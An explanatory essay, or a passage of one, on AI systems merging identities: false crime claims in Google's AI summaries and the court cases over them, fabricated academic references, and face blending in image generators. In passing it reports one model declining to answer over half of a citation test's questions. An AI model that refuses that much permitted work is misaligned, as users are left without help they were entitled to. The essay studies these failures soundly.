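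Google has serious replies. In the Delaware case, it argued that letters to its legal department did not show what the people responsible for the AI knew, and that the plaintiff should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem. A complaint also isn't proof, since people often deny true accusations, and publishers don't have to believe every denial.

A false AI summary is harder to correct than a newspaper article because it can return in a new form after a deletion, as Battle said his did on Bing. An engineer could honestly try to remove the claim, see it disappear, and reasonably think the job was done. If that happened with Keene, the Butner statement would be evidence of a failed repair rather than of deliberate or reckless publication.

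However, Keene's complaint was unusually easy to check, because the US Bureau of Prisons has a public inmate search and a free man can't be serving a life sentence. If Google did apologize privately, as he alleges, it will struggle to argue that nobody there believed him. Google could also have used a cruder fix than repairing the model, such as showing no AI summary for his name. The claims about MacIsaac disappeared within days, which suggests that the company can act quickly when it wants to.

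Google published one overview on May 24, 2025, before Keene's first complaint, so the complaint can't show what Google knew at the time. The Butner statement came more than a year later and repeated the life sentence Keene had already reported. That makes it his best evidence that Google had notice, as well as the clearest sign of a mix-up with Hall.

The statements about guns and the "kingpin" are weaker on both counts. The known complaints from 2025 concerned the life sentence, and telling Google that Keene wasn't a murderer would not have told it that he never sold guns. Google could also argue that these statements are substantially true, since US law allows small inaccuracies if the damaging core of a statement is accurate. That rule may cover calling a convicted marijuana conspirator a "kingpin". The claim of a weapons conspiracy is harder to excuse because that is a different crime.

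Google holds much of the evidence on notice. If the case continues, Keene can use discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant records, to find out who read his complaints, whether they could control the summaries, and what they did before June 15, 2026. The records might also show whether a page about Larry Hall was a source for the sentence about Butner.

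## The Aachen doctor and the other professor

The German doctor did not appear in any of the articles that Google's AI cited for his supposed crime, whereas James Keene at least appeared in the same story as the killer Google seems to have confused him with.

The doctor comes from the Rhineland and was chief physician and professor at a university hospital until the end of June 2026. On August 28 a colleague told him what came up in a Google search for his name and "Freistellung", the German word for releasing an employee from duties. The answer came from AI Mode, the part of Google Search where a model writes a full answer instead of listing links. According to Schebitz (2026), in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*, AI Mode wrote that he had harassed his secretary on a business trip and lost his job over it. It also wrote that he had received a suspended prison sentence for sexual coercion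 and a six-figure payment from an employment settlement.

None of this had happened to him, and nobody had ever filed a criminal complaint against him. The events concerned another former university professor.

According to Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, the doctor wrote to Google the same day, explained the mistake and asked it to remove the text. Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's formal warning on September 15 also failed, and searches with additional terms brought up similar texts. The doctor then applied for an urgent injunction. On September 24, 27 days after the colleague's tip, the regional court in Aachen banned three versions of the text.

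### Two professors, apparently from one hospital

Pfitzer describes the other man only as a former university professor. Schebitz writes that this man was apparently another former senior employee of the hospital where the Aachen doctor had worked. Neither writer mentions any similarity between the two men's names.

The composite identity combined the doctor's name and career with the other man's dismissal and conviction. It may have been more believable because the doctor really had just left his post, and a former patient who wondered why would have found an explanation in it.

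The linked newspaper articles did not name the doctor and may not have named the other man either. German newspapers usually withhold the names of people accused or convicted of crimes and describe them by their position, such as "a former clinic director". This protects the person, but the description can fit a colleague equally well. A model has only the text, without the local knowledge that may tell readers who is meant.

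The search itself probably encouraged the mistake. Another regional court, LG Berlin II (2026), explained in a case about imitation perfumes that Google's AI features respond to each query by drawing on other people's web pages and generating a new text likely to fit the query.

Suppose someone searches for an honest accountant's name and the word "theft". No page reports that he stole anything, so the search engine returns the closest matches, such as his staff profile, which matches the name, and an article about a theft at his firm, which matches the event. A model then has to write one answer from a page about a person and a page about a crime, which the query links. To avoid merging the accountant with the thief, it has to detect that no page contains both the name and the theft.

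This is an inference in the doctor's case, because nothing in the published accounts of the decision suggests that the court examined the retrieval step. But it fits the known facts, since the articles covered the event without naming him and his name came from the query.

An earlier case in Munich supports the same conclusion. Two publishers objected to AI Overviews that appeared when someone searched for a company name and "Betrugsmasche" ("scam"). Google's autocomplete had suggested the second word. Both overviews began with "Ja" ("yes"), as if the search had been a question, and then described a scam.

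### Author of the text, or someone who must stop it?

The Aachen court based its order on the general right of personality, which protects a person's dignity and reputation. *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?*, an analysis by the law firm Löffel Abrar, identifies the provisions as sections 823 and 1004 of the German Civil Code. Section 1004 lets property owners make someone stop interfering with their property, and courts apply it by analogy to attacks on reputation.

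The person who has to stop is called a "Störer", roughly an interferer. A direct Störer causes the infringement, while an indirect one knowingly contributes to it, for instance by hosting someone else's post. Neither has to be at fault, so the doctor didn't need to prove what anyone at Google knew or intended. Proving that is Keene's main difficulty under US law. But this claim got the doctor only an order to stop, not damages.

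Löffel Abrar and Pfitzer both report that the court treated Google as a Störer, but neither says which kind. Most of the court's reasoning suggests a direct one, since it comes close to treating Google as the author of AI Mode's statements. The court held that AI Mode makes new statements of its own by evaluating and connecting information from different sources, and that Google is responsible for them because it provides the feature.

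But the court also stressed that Google had known about the error since the doctor's first complaint and refused to act. An indirect Störer is also liable once it has clear notice of an obvious infringement, so Google might well have lost on either view. The decision is therefore weaker authority for holding Google responsible for a false answer before anyone has reported it.

The falsehood was unusually easy to establish. Whether a court has convicted someone is a matter of fact, the doctor swore that none had convicted him, and the judges already knew that the criminal case had been against someone else.

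One part of the reasoning is less convincing. According to the passage Pfitzer quotes, Google could have entered the doctor's objections into its own AI, which would have identified the statements as false. But chatbots often accept a user's correction whether or not it is right, so a man who really had been convicted might get the same result by denying it. Opening the linked articles and looking for the doctor's name would have been a better test.

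The court made its order without hearing Google, because the text was public and threatened the doctor's professional reputation. Google can object under German procedure, and the same court would then hear both sides. Neither Pfitzer nor Löffel Abrar, writing in October, mentions an objection.

### The publishers whom Google linked to scams

Much of the Aachen reasoning came from the Munich case, which Munich's first regional court, LG München I (2026), decided on May 28 after a hearing. The news reached the international press in June. The claimants were companies, but the error was similar:

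| | Munich publishers | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Google feature | AI Overview | AI Mode |
| Word searched with the name | "Scam" | "Release from duties" |
| Confused with | Companies linked to subscription traps | Another former professor |
| Google's first response | It referred them to an online form | It refused to act |
| First complaint to decision | 115 days | 27 days |
| Did the court hear Google first? | Yes | No |

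The overviews connected the publishers with companies they had nothing to do with. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different business, and it didn't mention the publishers. Such errors may be common. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) cites a study that found AI Overviews regularly contain facts their cited sources don't support.

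Some of the false claims may not have been conflations. The overviews also said that customers who had paid still received demands for payment, and Google produced online reviews with similar complaints about the publishers themselves. The court held that Google had to show such damaging claims were true, and that reviews by unknown users were not enough.

SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) frames the legal question as when a platform must treat an AI feature's output as its own statement. In 2018, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled that search engines must act only after specific notice of an infringement that is obvious at first glance. It reasoned that the internet would be unusable without search engines and that they can't be expected to investigate pages written by others.

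The Munich judges found that this reasoning didn't apply to AI Overviews. People can search the web without a summary. The overview had its own wording and structure, including a list of tips for victims, and only Google controls the algorithms that produced it. Google could also check the text by comparing it with the linked pages, without contacting whoever wrote them.

The court was also concerned about leaving victims without a remedy. The publishers couldn't sue the law firm over a connection it had never made. If Google were responsible only for obvious infringements, nobody would be responsible for a false connection that took some work to disprove. The court therefore classed Google as a direct Störer and denied it the protections that EU law gives to hosts of other people's content.

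This argument is particularly strong for conflation because a model can join two accurate pages about different people, so there may be no false page to remove. By contrast, if a search engine repeats a lie published on a website, the victim can pursue the website.

The court refused to ban a claim that the publishers worked with a particular debt collector, because the claim wasn't damaging enough to require Google to prove it was true and the publishers hadn't shown it was false. It also refused to ban a statement that appeared in neither overview. Google has to pay 80% of the court costs and faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the order.

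PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports that in September 2025 a Frankfurt court rejected an earlier complaint by plastic surgeons about a medical summary, because the judges considered the summary accurate when read in full. They thought that a false summary could still break competition law.

### Google's objections and its appeal

Google argued in Munich that it was only displaying other people's information and that the links made this clear. It said users knew not to trust AI blindly and could check for themselves. The court replied that a newspaper is liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline. An overview is also complete in itself, and this one contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that if users had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the benefit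 Google claimed for it.

Google has a better argument about scale. It can't have a person check every summary before it appears, and its lawyers said at the hearing that liability could make AI search impossible. The court replied that they had offered nothing to support this. But it also suggested that Google might have to check a particular statement only after someone reports it. The publishers had reported the statements at issue, so the judges didn't have to decide that point. If later courts adopt this limit, Google will mainly have to read complaints and compare the disputed text with its sources, even when the error isn't obvious.

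Google also said that the offending text no longer appeared. By then, its overviews included a warning not to confuse one of the names with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. The court still saw a risk of repetition because Google had given no binding promise, and nobody could rule out that its algorithms would produce the old claims again.

Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on June 12 that Google would appeal. In a statement quoted in Jacqueline So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026), Google said the case concerned "specific and narrow" errors, not the basic way AI Overviews display web content. Neither of the October articles on the Aachen order mentions a decision on the appeal. Under German law, urgent proceedings of this kind can't reach the Federal Court of Justice, so only an ordinary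 lawsuit could finally settle whether that court's 2018 rule covers AI summaries.

### Accuracy under the GDPR

The Munich publishers couldn't rely on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) because it protects only human beings. The doctor could have, although his injunction was reportedly based on the Civil Code.

Article 5 of the GDPR requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have false data about them corrected, and Article 17 gives them the right to have their data erased in some circumstances. An organization normally has a month to respond to a request, and the doctor got his injunction before that month was over.

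Conflation makes it harder to say what needs correcting. AI Mode wrongly attributed a conviction to the doctor, but the articles behind its answer may have been accurate about the other professor. The doctor's right to accuracy requires Google to stop attaching the articles' contents to his name, but it doesn't require anyone to remove the articles.

Complaints against chatbot makers have moved slowly. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong birth date for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date but could block answers containing the person's name, which would also block everything else about the person. Ireland's regulator took over the complaint in September 2024 and was still handling it in March 2025.

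That month noyb filed another complaint, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man. ChatGPT had told him that he was serving 21 years for murdering two of his sons. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, but the murders never happened. No one has identified another man who committed this crime, so ChatGPT seems to have invented it rather than confused Holmen with someone else. OpenAI had displayed a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A group of European regulators examining ChatGPT had concluded in 2024 that such warnings are useful but don't satisfy the duty of accuracy.

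German civil courts have been faster, at least on urgent applications. Besides the Google cases, Pfitzer mentions a comparable decision about Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

### Correcting an answer and correcting a model

The Aachen order bans three versions of the text, but AI Mode writes a new one for every query. The claim could therefore return in other words, as Battle said happened on Bing. German courts usually extend a ban to statements with essentially the same content, but Google then has to recognize the banned claim in its new wording.

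A company can avoid this by blocking a name. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT stopped responding when it was about to write certain names, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley, both of whom it had falsely accused in 2023. A filter like this stops the false story without changing what the model learned in training. It also blocks true statements about the person and about anyone else with the same name. If Google blocked the doctor's name in AI Mode, a dentist with the same name would disappear from its answers too.

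Correcting the model itself is harder. When a chatbot answers from memory, as ChatGPT apparently did with the birth date, the information is spread across billions of numbers, with no entry for the person that an engineer can open and change. Developers can train the model further, but changing one fact may disturb others. By the time Holmen complained, ChatGPT was searching the web for information about him and no longer told the story, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model.

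European regulators have not agreed whether data protection rights reach that far. Hamburg's regulator argued in July 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data, so a person can demand correction of what a chatbot says but not of the model. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, concluded that models trained on personal data can't always be considered anonymous and that regulators must assess them case by case.

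Correcting the model might help the doctor little in any case. If the merger happened as the search results suggest, the model may have had accurate information about both men's careers and still joined a page about one to a page about the other. The fault would then lie in how Google's system fetched and combined the pages. Google could address it there, for instance by not attaching a conviction to a name unless one of the sources contains both. That rule should have stopped the answer about the doctor, since none of the linked articles named him. It might not have helped Jeffery Battle, because the article about his namesake contained almost the same name.

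## References assembled from several real papers

An academic reference credits named people with a particular piece of work. When a language model writes a false reference, it can attribute a researcher's work to somebody else, much as Google's AI Mode attributed another professor's conviction to the Aachen doctor. The consequences of a false reference are usually milder.

The best-documented examples come from NeurIPS, one of the leading conferences on AI. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, publicized 100 false references in papers from the December 2025 conference. Its software scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers, and its staff checked what the software flagged. The 100 references appeared in 53 papers, each of which had passed review by three to five experts. Most of the papers had one or two, but one had 13.

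The list is probably far from complete. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, ran their own checking program on the proceedings of several conferences. They counted references to works that don't exist and references to real works with substantially wrong author lists, but not slips such as a wrong year. They found at least two likely false references in roughly one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers, whereas GPTZero had found at least one in only about one in ninety.

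### Which false references merge people

In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted GPTZero's 100 references by their most obvious fault. Some faults involve an identifier such as a DOI, a permanent code that should lead to one publication.

| Ansari's category | Number | What is wrong | Conflation or fabrication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66 | The authors, title and journal match no real work | Fabrication |
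| Partial attribute corruption | 27 | Some details come from a real paper and others don't | Could be either |
| Identifier hijacking | 4 | A working identifier leads to a different paper | Could be either |
| Placeholder hallucination | 2 | The model left blanks, such as "Firstname Lastname" | Fabrication |
| Semantic hallucination | 1 | A plausible title doesn't exist | Fabrication |

The last column doesn't come from Ansari. A reference conflates people if it credits a real paper to someone who didn't write it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with Andrej Karpathy. A reference to a paper that doesn't exist is a fabrication, even if every name on it is real. At most about a third of the 100 can therefore be conflations, and probably fewer are.

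Even that limit is rough. Ansari did all the sorting alone and acknowledges that the line between the two largest categories can be unclear. The 66 total fabrications should by definition have invented identifiers, but Ansari's notes on secondary faults suggest that some had working identifiers for other people's papers.

The 27 mixed references contain several kinds of error. Some give real authors a title that isn't theirs. One credits nine power engineers, led by Mario Paolone, with "A benchmark model for power system stability controls". The nine did publish a paper together in 2020, but under a different title and with a different publisher. Ansari doesn't trace the false title to anyone else's paper, so as far as anyone has shown, it is made up.

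Other references keep some of a real paper's authors and add strangers. Ansari doesn't count these separately, but a study outside NeurIPS counted wrong author lists. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to fill in missing references in biomedical texts. In 7,478 cases a model named a real paper, gave a working identifier for it and listed at least one individual author. The author list was wrong in 48% of these cases, or about 15% of all the models' answers. Typically the first author was right and the model had made up the others. The researchers didn't check whether the added names belonged to real scientists, so it's unknown how many of these errors were conflation and how many were fabrication.

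Nobody seems to have counted how often real papers are credited to someone with the same name as the author. You can't see this error in a printed reference, because "J. Li" looks the same whichever J. Li the writer has in mind. The mistake happens later, when a reader or a database matches the name to the wrong person. An ORCID identifier would identify the right one, but references seldom include it.

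### One NeurIPS reference, field by field

One of the 27 mixed references does transfer credit between real people. It cites a paper about MuSR, a test of how well language models reason in several steps:

| Field | In the false reference | In the real paper |
|---|---|---|
| Title | MuSR: Testing the limits of chain-of-thought with multistep soft reasoning | The same |
| First two authors | Zayne Sprague, Xi Ye | The same |
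| Middle authors | Kyle Richardson | Kaj Bostrom, Swarat Chaudhuri |
| Last author | Greg Durrett | The same |
| Conference | EMNLP | ICLR |
| Year | 2023 | 2024 |

Only the third row contains a conflation. Richardson is a real researcher in the same field, and the reference lists him as a co-author of a paper that Bostrom and Chaudhuri helped write. The conference is wrong. The year may come from the draft that the MuSR team posted online in October 2023.

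A reviewer who searched for the title would have found the paper immediately. They would have noticed the error only by comparing the author lists, and they would have had little reason to do that because the four names were plausible and came from the right field.

Errors like this can arise even when an author has the right paper in mind. The NeurIPS organizers told Fortune (2026) that authors may have given a model a partial description of a source and asked for a formatted reference. The model would then fill in whatever the description left out. If the author remembered only the title and "Sprague et al.", the middle names would have come from the model.

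### Why references invite merging

When it answers from memory, a model writes a reference from left to right, like any other text. The probability of the whole is a product of steps:

$$P(\text{reference}) = P(\text{authors}) \times P(\text{title} \mid \text{authors}) \times P(\text{journal} \mid \text{authors, title}) \times \cdots$$

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor can be fairly high because researchers return to the same topics, colleagues and journals. But the product doesn't require any single paper to contain the whole combination.

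Suppose Helen Marsh, the invented gannet biologist, published two papers, one with Osei on nesting, in the journal *Ibis*, and one with Lund on diet, in *Bird Study*. Two co-authors, two titles and two journals can form eight references, of which only two are real. Two of the six false ones have only the journal wrong. The other four credit Osei with the diet paper or Lund with the nesting paper. A model that has learned the pieces but not which ones belong together could write any of the eight, and each would look normal to an ornithologist.

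Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, analyze an AI-generated reference in which this went further. It credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a 2022 article on "Single-session interventions for mental health" in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. The article doesn't exist and the DOI leads nowhere, but Schleider has published on such interventions for teenagers, and Abel and Weisz have published with Schleider. The volume number is right for 2022, the page numbers are plausible, and the DOI begins like others from that journal.

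The head of another company that checks references calls these "Frankenstein" citations. The name fits how they are put together, though this one takes nothing away from anyone. Its parts come from several real papers, but the claim that these three people wrote this article is fabricated.

A false reference usually contains more than one error. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) collected 957 false references that had led two conferences to reject submissions. Their program, CiteTracer, found an average of 2.24 kinds of error in each one it caught. One error probably leads to the next, because after a model writes a wrong co-author, the most likely title or conference may be one that fits that person.

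Famous papers are an exception, as Zhong and colleagues found, probably because the model has seen the complete reference so often.

A false reference can also come from an earlier false reference. Ansari found that one of the 100, for a paper called "Neuralrgb-d", had already appeared in the first version of another team's preprint, a paper posted online before peer review. That team later removed the reference. Ansari suggests that a model had learned the error from the preprint. But a person may have copied it from there, or both teams may have gotten it from the same model. We can't tell which from the matching text.

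### From the first experiments to current models

Researchers began measuring the problem soon after ChatGPT came out. In 2023 Walters and Wilder had it write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references. They found that 55% of the works GPT-3.5 cited didn't exist, compared with 18% for GPT-4. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, report that figures in studies from 2023 to 2025 ranged from 19.9% to 91.4%.

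Another experiment from 2023 tried to catch false references without looking anything up. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal and colleagues asked a model for references and then asked it several times, in separate conversations, who had written each one. It often gave the right authors for real works but tended to name different people each time for invented ones, so disagreement among its answers was a useful warning sign.

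This method is less suited to detecting conflation. A model that always credits Karpathy with the AlexNet paper would pass because its answers agree, and a real paper might look invented if the model can't name its authors.

Topaz and colleagues report the most useful recent rates. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked 26 models, released between March 2023 and May 2026, to supply it without searching the web. Of 24,518 answers, 55% named a paper that didn't exist, and only 15% were right in every detail. The five models released in 2026 did better: 35% of their answers named a nonexistent paper, and 32% were right in every detail. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented papers, 10%, but it declined to answer more than half the time. Among the answers it did give, 21% named invented papers.

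The ability to name a real paper and the ability to name its authors turned out to be quite separate:

| Model | Real paper with a working identifier (% of answers) | Authors right (% of those papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6 | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8 | 68.4 |
| GPT-4o | 47.1 | 29.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.4 | 21.6 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers almost as often as Claude Opus 4.6, but it got the authors wrong more than twice as often as it got them right. Scoring only whether the papers existed would have rated the two models about equal.

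These rates don't show how often people publish such references, because authors catch some of them and many references don't come from a model. The choice of passages also favored errors, since 50 of the 69 came from places where a false reference had already appeared in print. The researchers report that adjusting for the mix of passages didn't change their conclusions.

Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint collections and PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical articles. They searched several databases for each cited title. Such a search always misses some genuine titles, so they treated only the excess over the share missing before language models became common as AI errors. In August 2025 the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a biology collection, to 1.91% on SSRN, which covers mainly social science and law.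 They estimate 146,932 false references across the four collections in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued.

Almost all the references included in that number are fabrications. The method treats a reference with a real title and the wrong authors as genuine, so the MuSR reference would have passed. Zhao and colleagues think such cases are relatively minor, but Topaz and colleagues' results suggest that wrong author lists are common whenever a model writes the reference from memory.

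Topaz's team, in an audit published in *The Lancet*, found only 4,046 false references in 2,810 biomedical papers between January 2023 and February 2026, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), which compares the two audits. Zhao and colleagues estimate about twice that many in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. Topaz's team checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number and tried to establish that each one they counted was false, whereas Zhao's larger figure is a statistical excess. The true total is probably between the two. Both audits found a steep rise. In the *Lancet* data, the share of papers with a false reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

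### Who gains credit and who loses it

A person credited with a false reference may never hear of it. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, learned of one when Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, notified him that a dental journal had cited him. Naddaf and Quill report that the title resembled one of his preprints, but the reference placed it in *Nature* and gave a DOI that didn't lead to it. A co-author of the dental paper called it "a corrupted citation" that came from a language model's suggestion. The dental journal corrected the reference in March 2026. The reference named the right person and involved nobody else's work, but it got the details of his preprint wrong.

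Sarah Richardson learned of a false citation involving her own work when the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to the scholars concerned. Retraction Watch treated this as unusual enough for a headline in *Above and beyond* (2026).

False references tend to name people who are already well known. When Zhao and colleagues could match the names on missing papers to real researchers, those researchers had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than researchers named in comparable real references. They were also somewhat more likely to have male names. But names on the missing papers were 22.2% less likely to match any researcher than names in real references, which again suggests that many were invented.

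To avoid confusing namesakes, Zhao and colleagues accepted a match only if the citing paper was close in subject to the researcher's own work. This check would not separate two people with the same name in the same field, so namesakes may account for some of the apparent favoritism. They probably don't account for most of it, because models also favor well-known people in other tasks.

False credit for a paper can be a nuisance to a researcher as well as a benefit. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, found a reference that credits several prominent scholars in the field with a paper from 2023. They didn't write it and published nothing together that year. Anyone who relies on the citing paper will think these scholars support a claim they may never have considered.

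The people who lose credit get less attention. Models tend to get the first author right and replace the others, so co-authors lose the credit, including the head of the laboratory, who is often listed last in biomedical papers. How much they lose depends on how a database counts citations. If it matches papers by identifier, Bostrom and Chaudhuri would still get the citation that a bad reference denied them in print, but they might not if it relies on names.

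Databases can also list papers that don't exist. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay describes one such entry that had 43 citations. It was for a nonexistent paper attributed to Williamson and Piattoeva, who are real and have written on similar topics. Tay points out that such references are older than language models, since people copy from each other's lists without opening the source.

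A false paper becomes harder to detect once it has a Google Scholar entry. As a last step, Zhao and colleagues counted a reference as genuine if Google Scholar showed consistent evidence that several papers had cited the same title. This rule keeps real but obscure works from being counted as false, but it would also count the nonexistent paper with 43 citations as genuine. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that match no publication, so audits that depend on Google Scholar may miss more false references each year.

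Few of these errors get corrected. According to 林's (2026) interview with Topaz, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers in the Lancet audit when his team checked. Peer review doesn't catch many of them either. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints with missing references, and 85.3% of the false references were still there.

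### Does checking the identifier solve the problem?

Checking that every reference has a working DOI catches many invented ones, including the one about single-session interventions. But a working DOI may lead to a different paper from the one cited.

Another NeurIPS reference credits Alex Wang, Rishi Bommasani, Dan Hendrycks and two others with "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL: A single transformer for all tasks". Its identifier works but leads to a survey of prompting methods by Pengfei Liu and five colleagues. EFL is a real method from another team. Someone who clicked the link and saw a paper about language models might not have checked further. A database that followed the identifier would have given Liu's team a citation for a paper they didn't write.

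Ansari lists identifier hijacking as the main fault in only four of the 100 references but as a secondary fault in another 29, so about a third of the false references would apparently pass a check that the link works. Topaz and colleagues also saw a model give the exact title of a study on fat tissue and heart disease with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics.

A better check compares the title in the reference with the title at the link. That would expose the EFL reference and the orthodontics number, but it would miss wrong authors. All of the real papers that Topaz and colleagues matched to a working identifier would pass, though nearly half of them were listed with the wrong authors. For conflation, this is the most serious gap, because the identifier confirms that the paper exists, which makes the false names more believable.

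Checking identifiers also rejects genuine papers. *MuninAI* (2026) cites a test by Rao and Callison-Burch on 931 papers in which models got the DOI wrong more consistently than any other field. In the experiment by Topaz and colleagues, 12% of all answers named a real paper but gave no identifier that led to it. Many genuine references also have no identifier. Of the 125.6 million references in the Lancet audit, about 28 million had neither a DOI nor a PubMed number.

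The remaining option is to compare every field with a reliable record. Li and colleagues tested how well several systems do this. They took real references, altered one field in each, and asked the systems to find the error in a PDF:

| System | Found altered authors (%) | Found altered identifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 77.2 | 96.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.2 | 96.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.8 | 64.6 |
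| GPTZero | 34.5 | 33.3 |
| CiteTracer | 99.0 | 100.0 |

The three chatbots were much worse at finding wrong authors than wrong identifiers. CiteTracer found almost every error, which isn't surprising, since Li and colleagues designed both the program and the test around the same list of errors. But it also wrongly flagged 69 of 1,015 genuine references as false, or about 7%. False references usually make up less than 1% of a real bibliography, so at that rate most of the references it flagged would be genuine, and a person would have to check them.

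In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 41.5% of researchers said they copy formatted references without checking them. Downloading the complete record from the registry that issued the identifier is simpler than checking, and no model has to write the names.

A model can produce false references even when it is given the right identifiers. In July 2026 the journal PNAS retracted a commentary on the aging brain partly over its references. According to 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, the two authors had given Microsoft Copilot a list of PubMed numbers and asked it to format them as references. Each number should have led to exactly one paper, but most of the references Copilot produced matched nothing in public databases, and the authors submitted them without checking them.

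## Pictures of Barack Obama with Jackie Chan

Image generators can also merge people by mixing their faces. In *Text-image guided Diffusion Model for generating Deepfake celebrity interactions*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2023) used the open image model Stable Diffusion to generate ten pictures from the prompt "a picture of Obama chatting with Jackie Chan". Six had fused facial features, with the two men looking much alike, mostly like Chan with something of Obama mixed in.

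This is identity blending, the image equivalent of language models merging people in biographies. The test was tiny, with one prompt and ten pictures that the researchers apparently judged by eye, and the model is long out of date. But newer systems have the same problem. *MultiBind* (Tian, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on group pictures, and even the two most accurate blended faces in about a quarter of the pictures.

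### From noise to a picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. Its developers trained it to predict the random noise they had added to real pictures. To make a new picture, a program starts from pure noise, uses the model to predict the noise in the image, subtracts some of it, and repeats. Chen and colleagues used 50 steps. The broad layout forms first. In *Identity Decoupling for Multi-Subject Personalization of Text-to-Image Models*, Jang, Jo and colleagues (2024) found that the first ten steps settled almost everything except fine detail in a later version called SDXL.

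The model works on a compressed grid in which each cell stands for a small patch of the final picture. At every step it has to make the patches fit the prompt and fit one another, and it does both with a calculation called attention. Each patch gets a list of numbers called a query. Each possible source of information gets a key, which determines how well it matches a query, and a value, which holds the information itself. Multiplying queries by keys gives a score for each pair, and a function called softmax turns a patch's scores into weights that add up to 1. The patch then receives the weighted average of the values:

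$$\text{output} = \text{softmax}(QK^{\top})\,V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain all the queries, keys and values.

In cross-attention, the sources are the words of the prompt, which is how the name "Obama" affects one part of the picture more than another. In self-attention, the sources are the other patches of the same picture, which helps a left eye match the right one.

### How one face reaches another

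Both kinds of attention take averages, so both can mix people. For example, a patch that should become Obama's cheek might have a score of 2 for "Obama" and 0 for "Chan". If we ignore all other words, softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the scores are 0.5 and 0, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38, so more than a third of what the patch receives comes from the wrong name. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, and the model repeats the calculation in many layers at every step.

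*Cones 2* (2023) attributes mixed features to this kind of overlap, where two subjects' words are both active in the same region. To prevent it, the method gives each subject a box and weakens the influence of the other subjects' words inside that box.

In the second route, features pass from one part of the picture to another. Dahary, Patashnik and colleagues traced this in *Be Yourself* with pictures of a crab and a frog. Patches on one animal's eye or leg gave weight to the same body part on the other, and Stable Diffusion drew both animals with a crab's color and a frog's toe pads. Two human faces have the same parts in the same arrangement, so features presumably pass at least as easily between people.

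*Improving Multi-Subject Consistency in Open-Domain Image Generation with Isolation and Reposition Attention* (2024) measured the exchange. In pictures with two characters, a character's patches responded more strongly to the other character (0.1168 on average) than to the background (0.1037). The difference was larger with three characters (0.1360 versus 0.1001). One picture in the paper merges a pirate and another man into a hybrid.

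Blocking only one kind of leakage isn't enough, according to Dahary and colleagues, because the two kinds reinforce each other. In *ID-Patch*, for example, Zhang, Zhi and colleagues (2024) asked an earlier system, InstantFamily, for a man and a woman standing together, and supplied a reference face for the man only. InstantFamily restricts cross-attention so that a reference face should affect only the area around that person's head, but the man's identity still leaked into the other figure. Zhang and colleagues attribute such leaks partly to imprecise or overlapping head areas, and partly to self-attention and to convolution, a type of layer that mixes neighboring patches.

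To make a coherent picture, a model needs its patches to exchange information, so Dahary and colleagues block only the exchange between different subjects. Each subject's patches can still draw on that subject and the background.

The details also vary between models. Jang and colleagues found that in SDXL, the word "bear" was highly active in the region where the model was drawing a bird. Methods that rely on each word marking its own region are of little use when words overlap like this, and one such method often lost or mixed subjects in their tests. Newer kinds of model also have this problem. *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes leakage in systems that generate sound and video together, including leakage between the sound and the video.

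### Why lookalikes are harder to separate

Similar subjects produce similar queries. Dahary and colleagues had Stable Diffusion draw a kitten, a puppy, a hamster and a squirrel in separate pictures and plotted the queries of each animal's patches. The kitten's and puppy's queries overlapped slightly, while the hamster's and squirrel's were thoroughly mixed. When the model drew each pair together, the puppy got a kitten's raised ears and triangular nose, and the squirrel got the hamster's pink feet.

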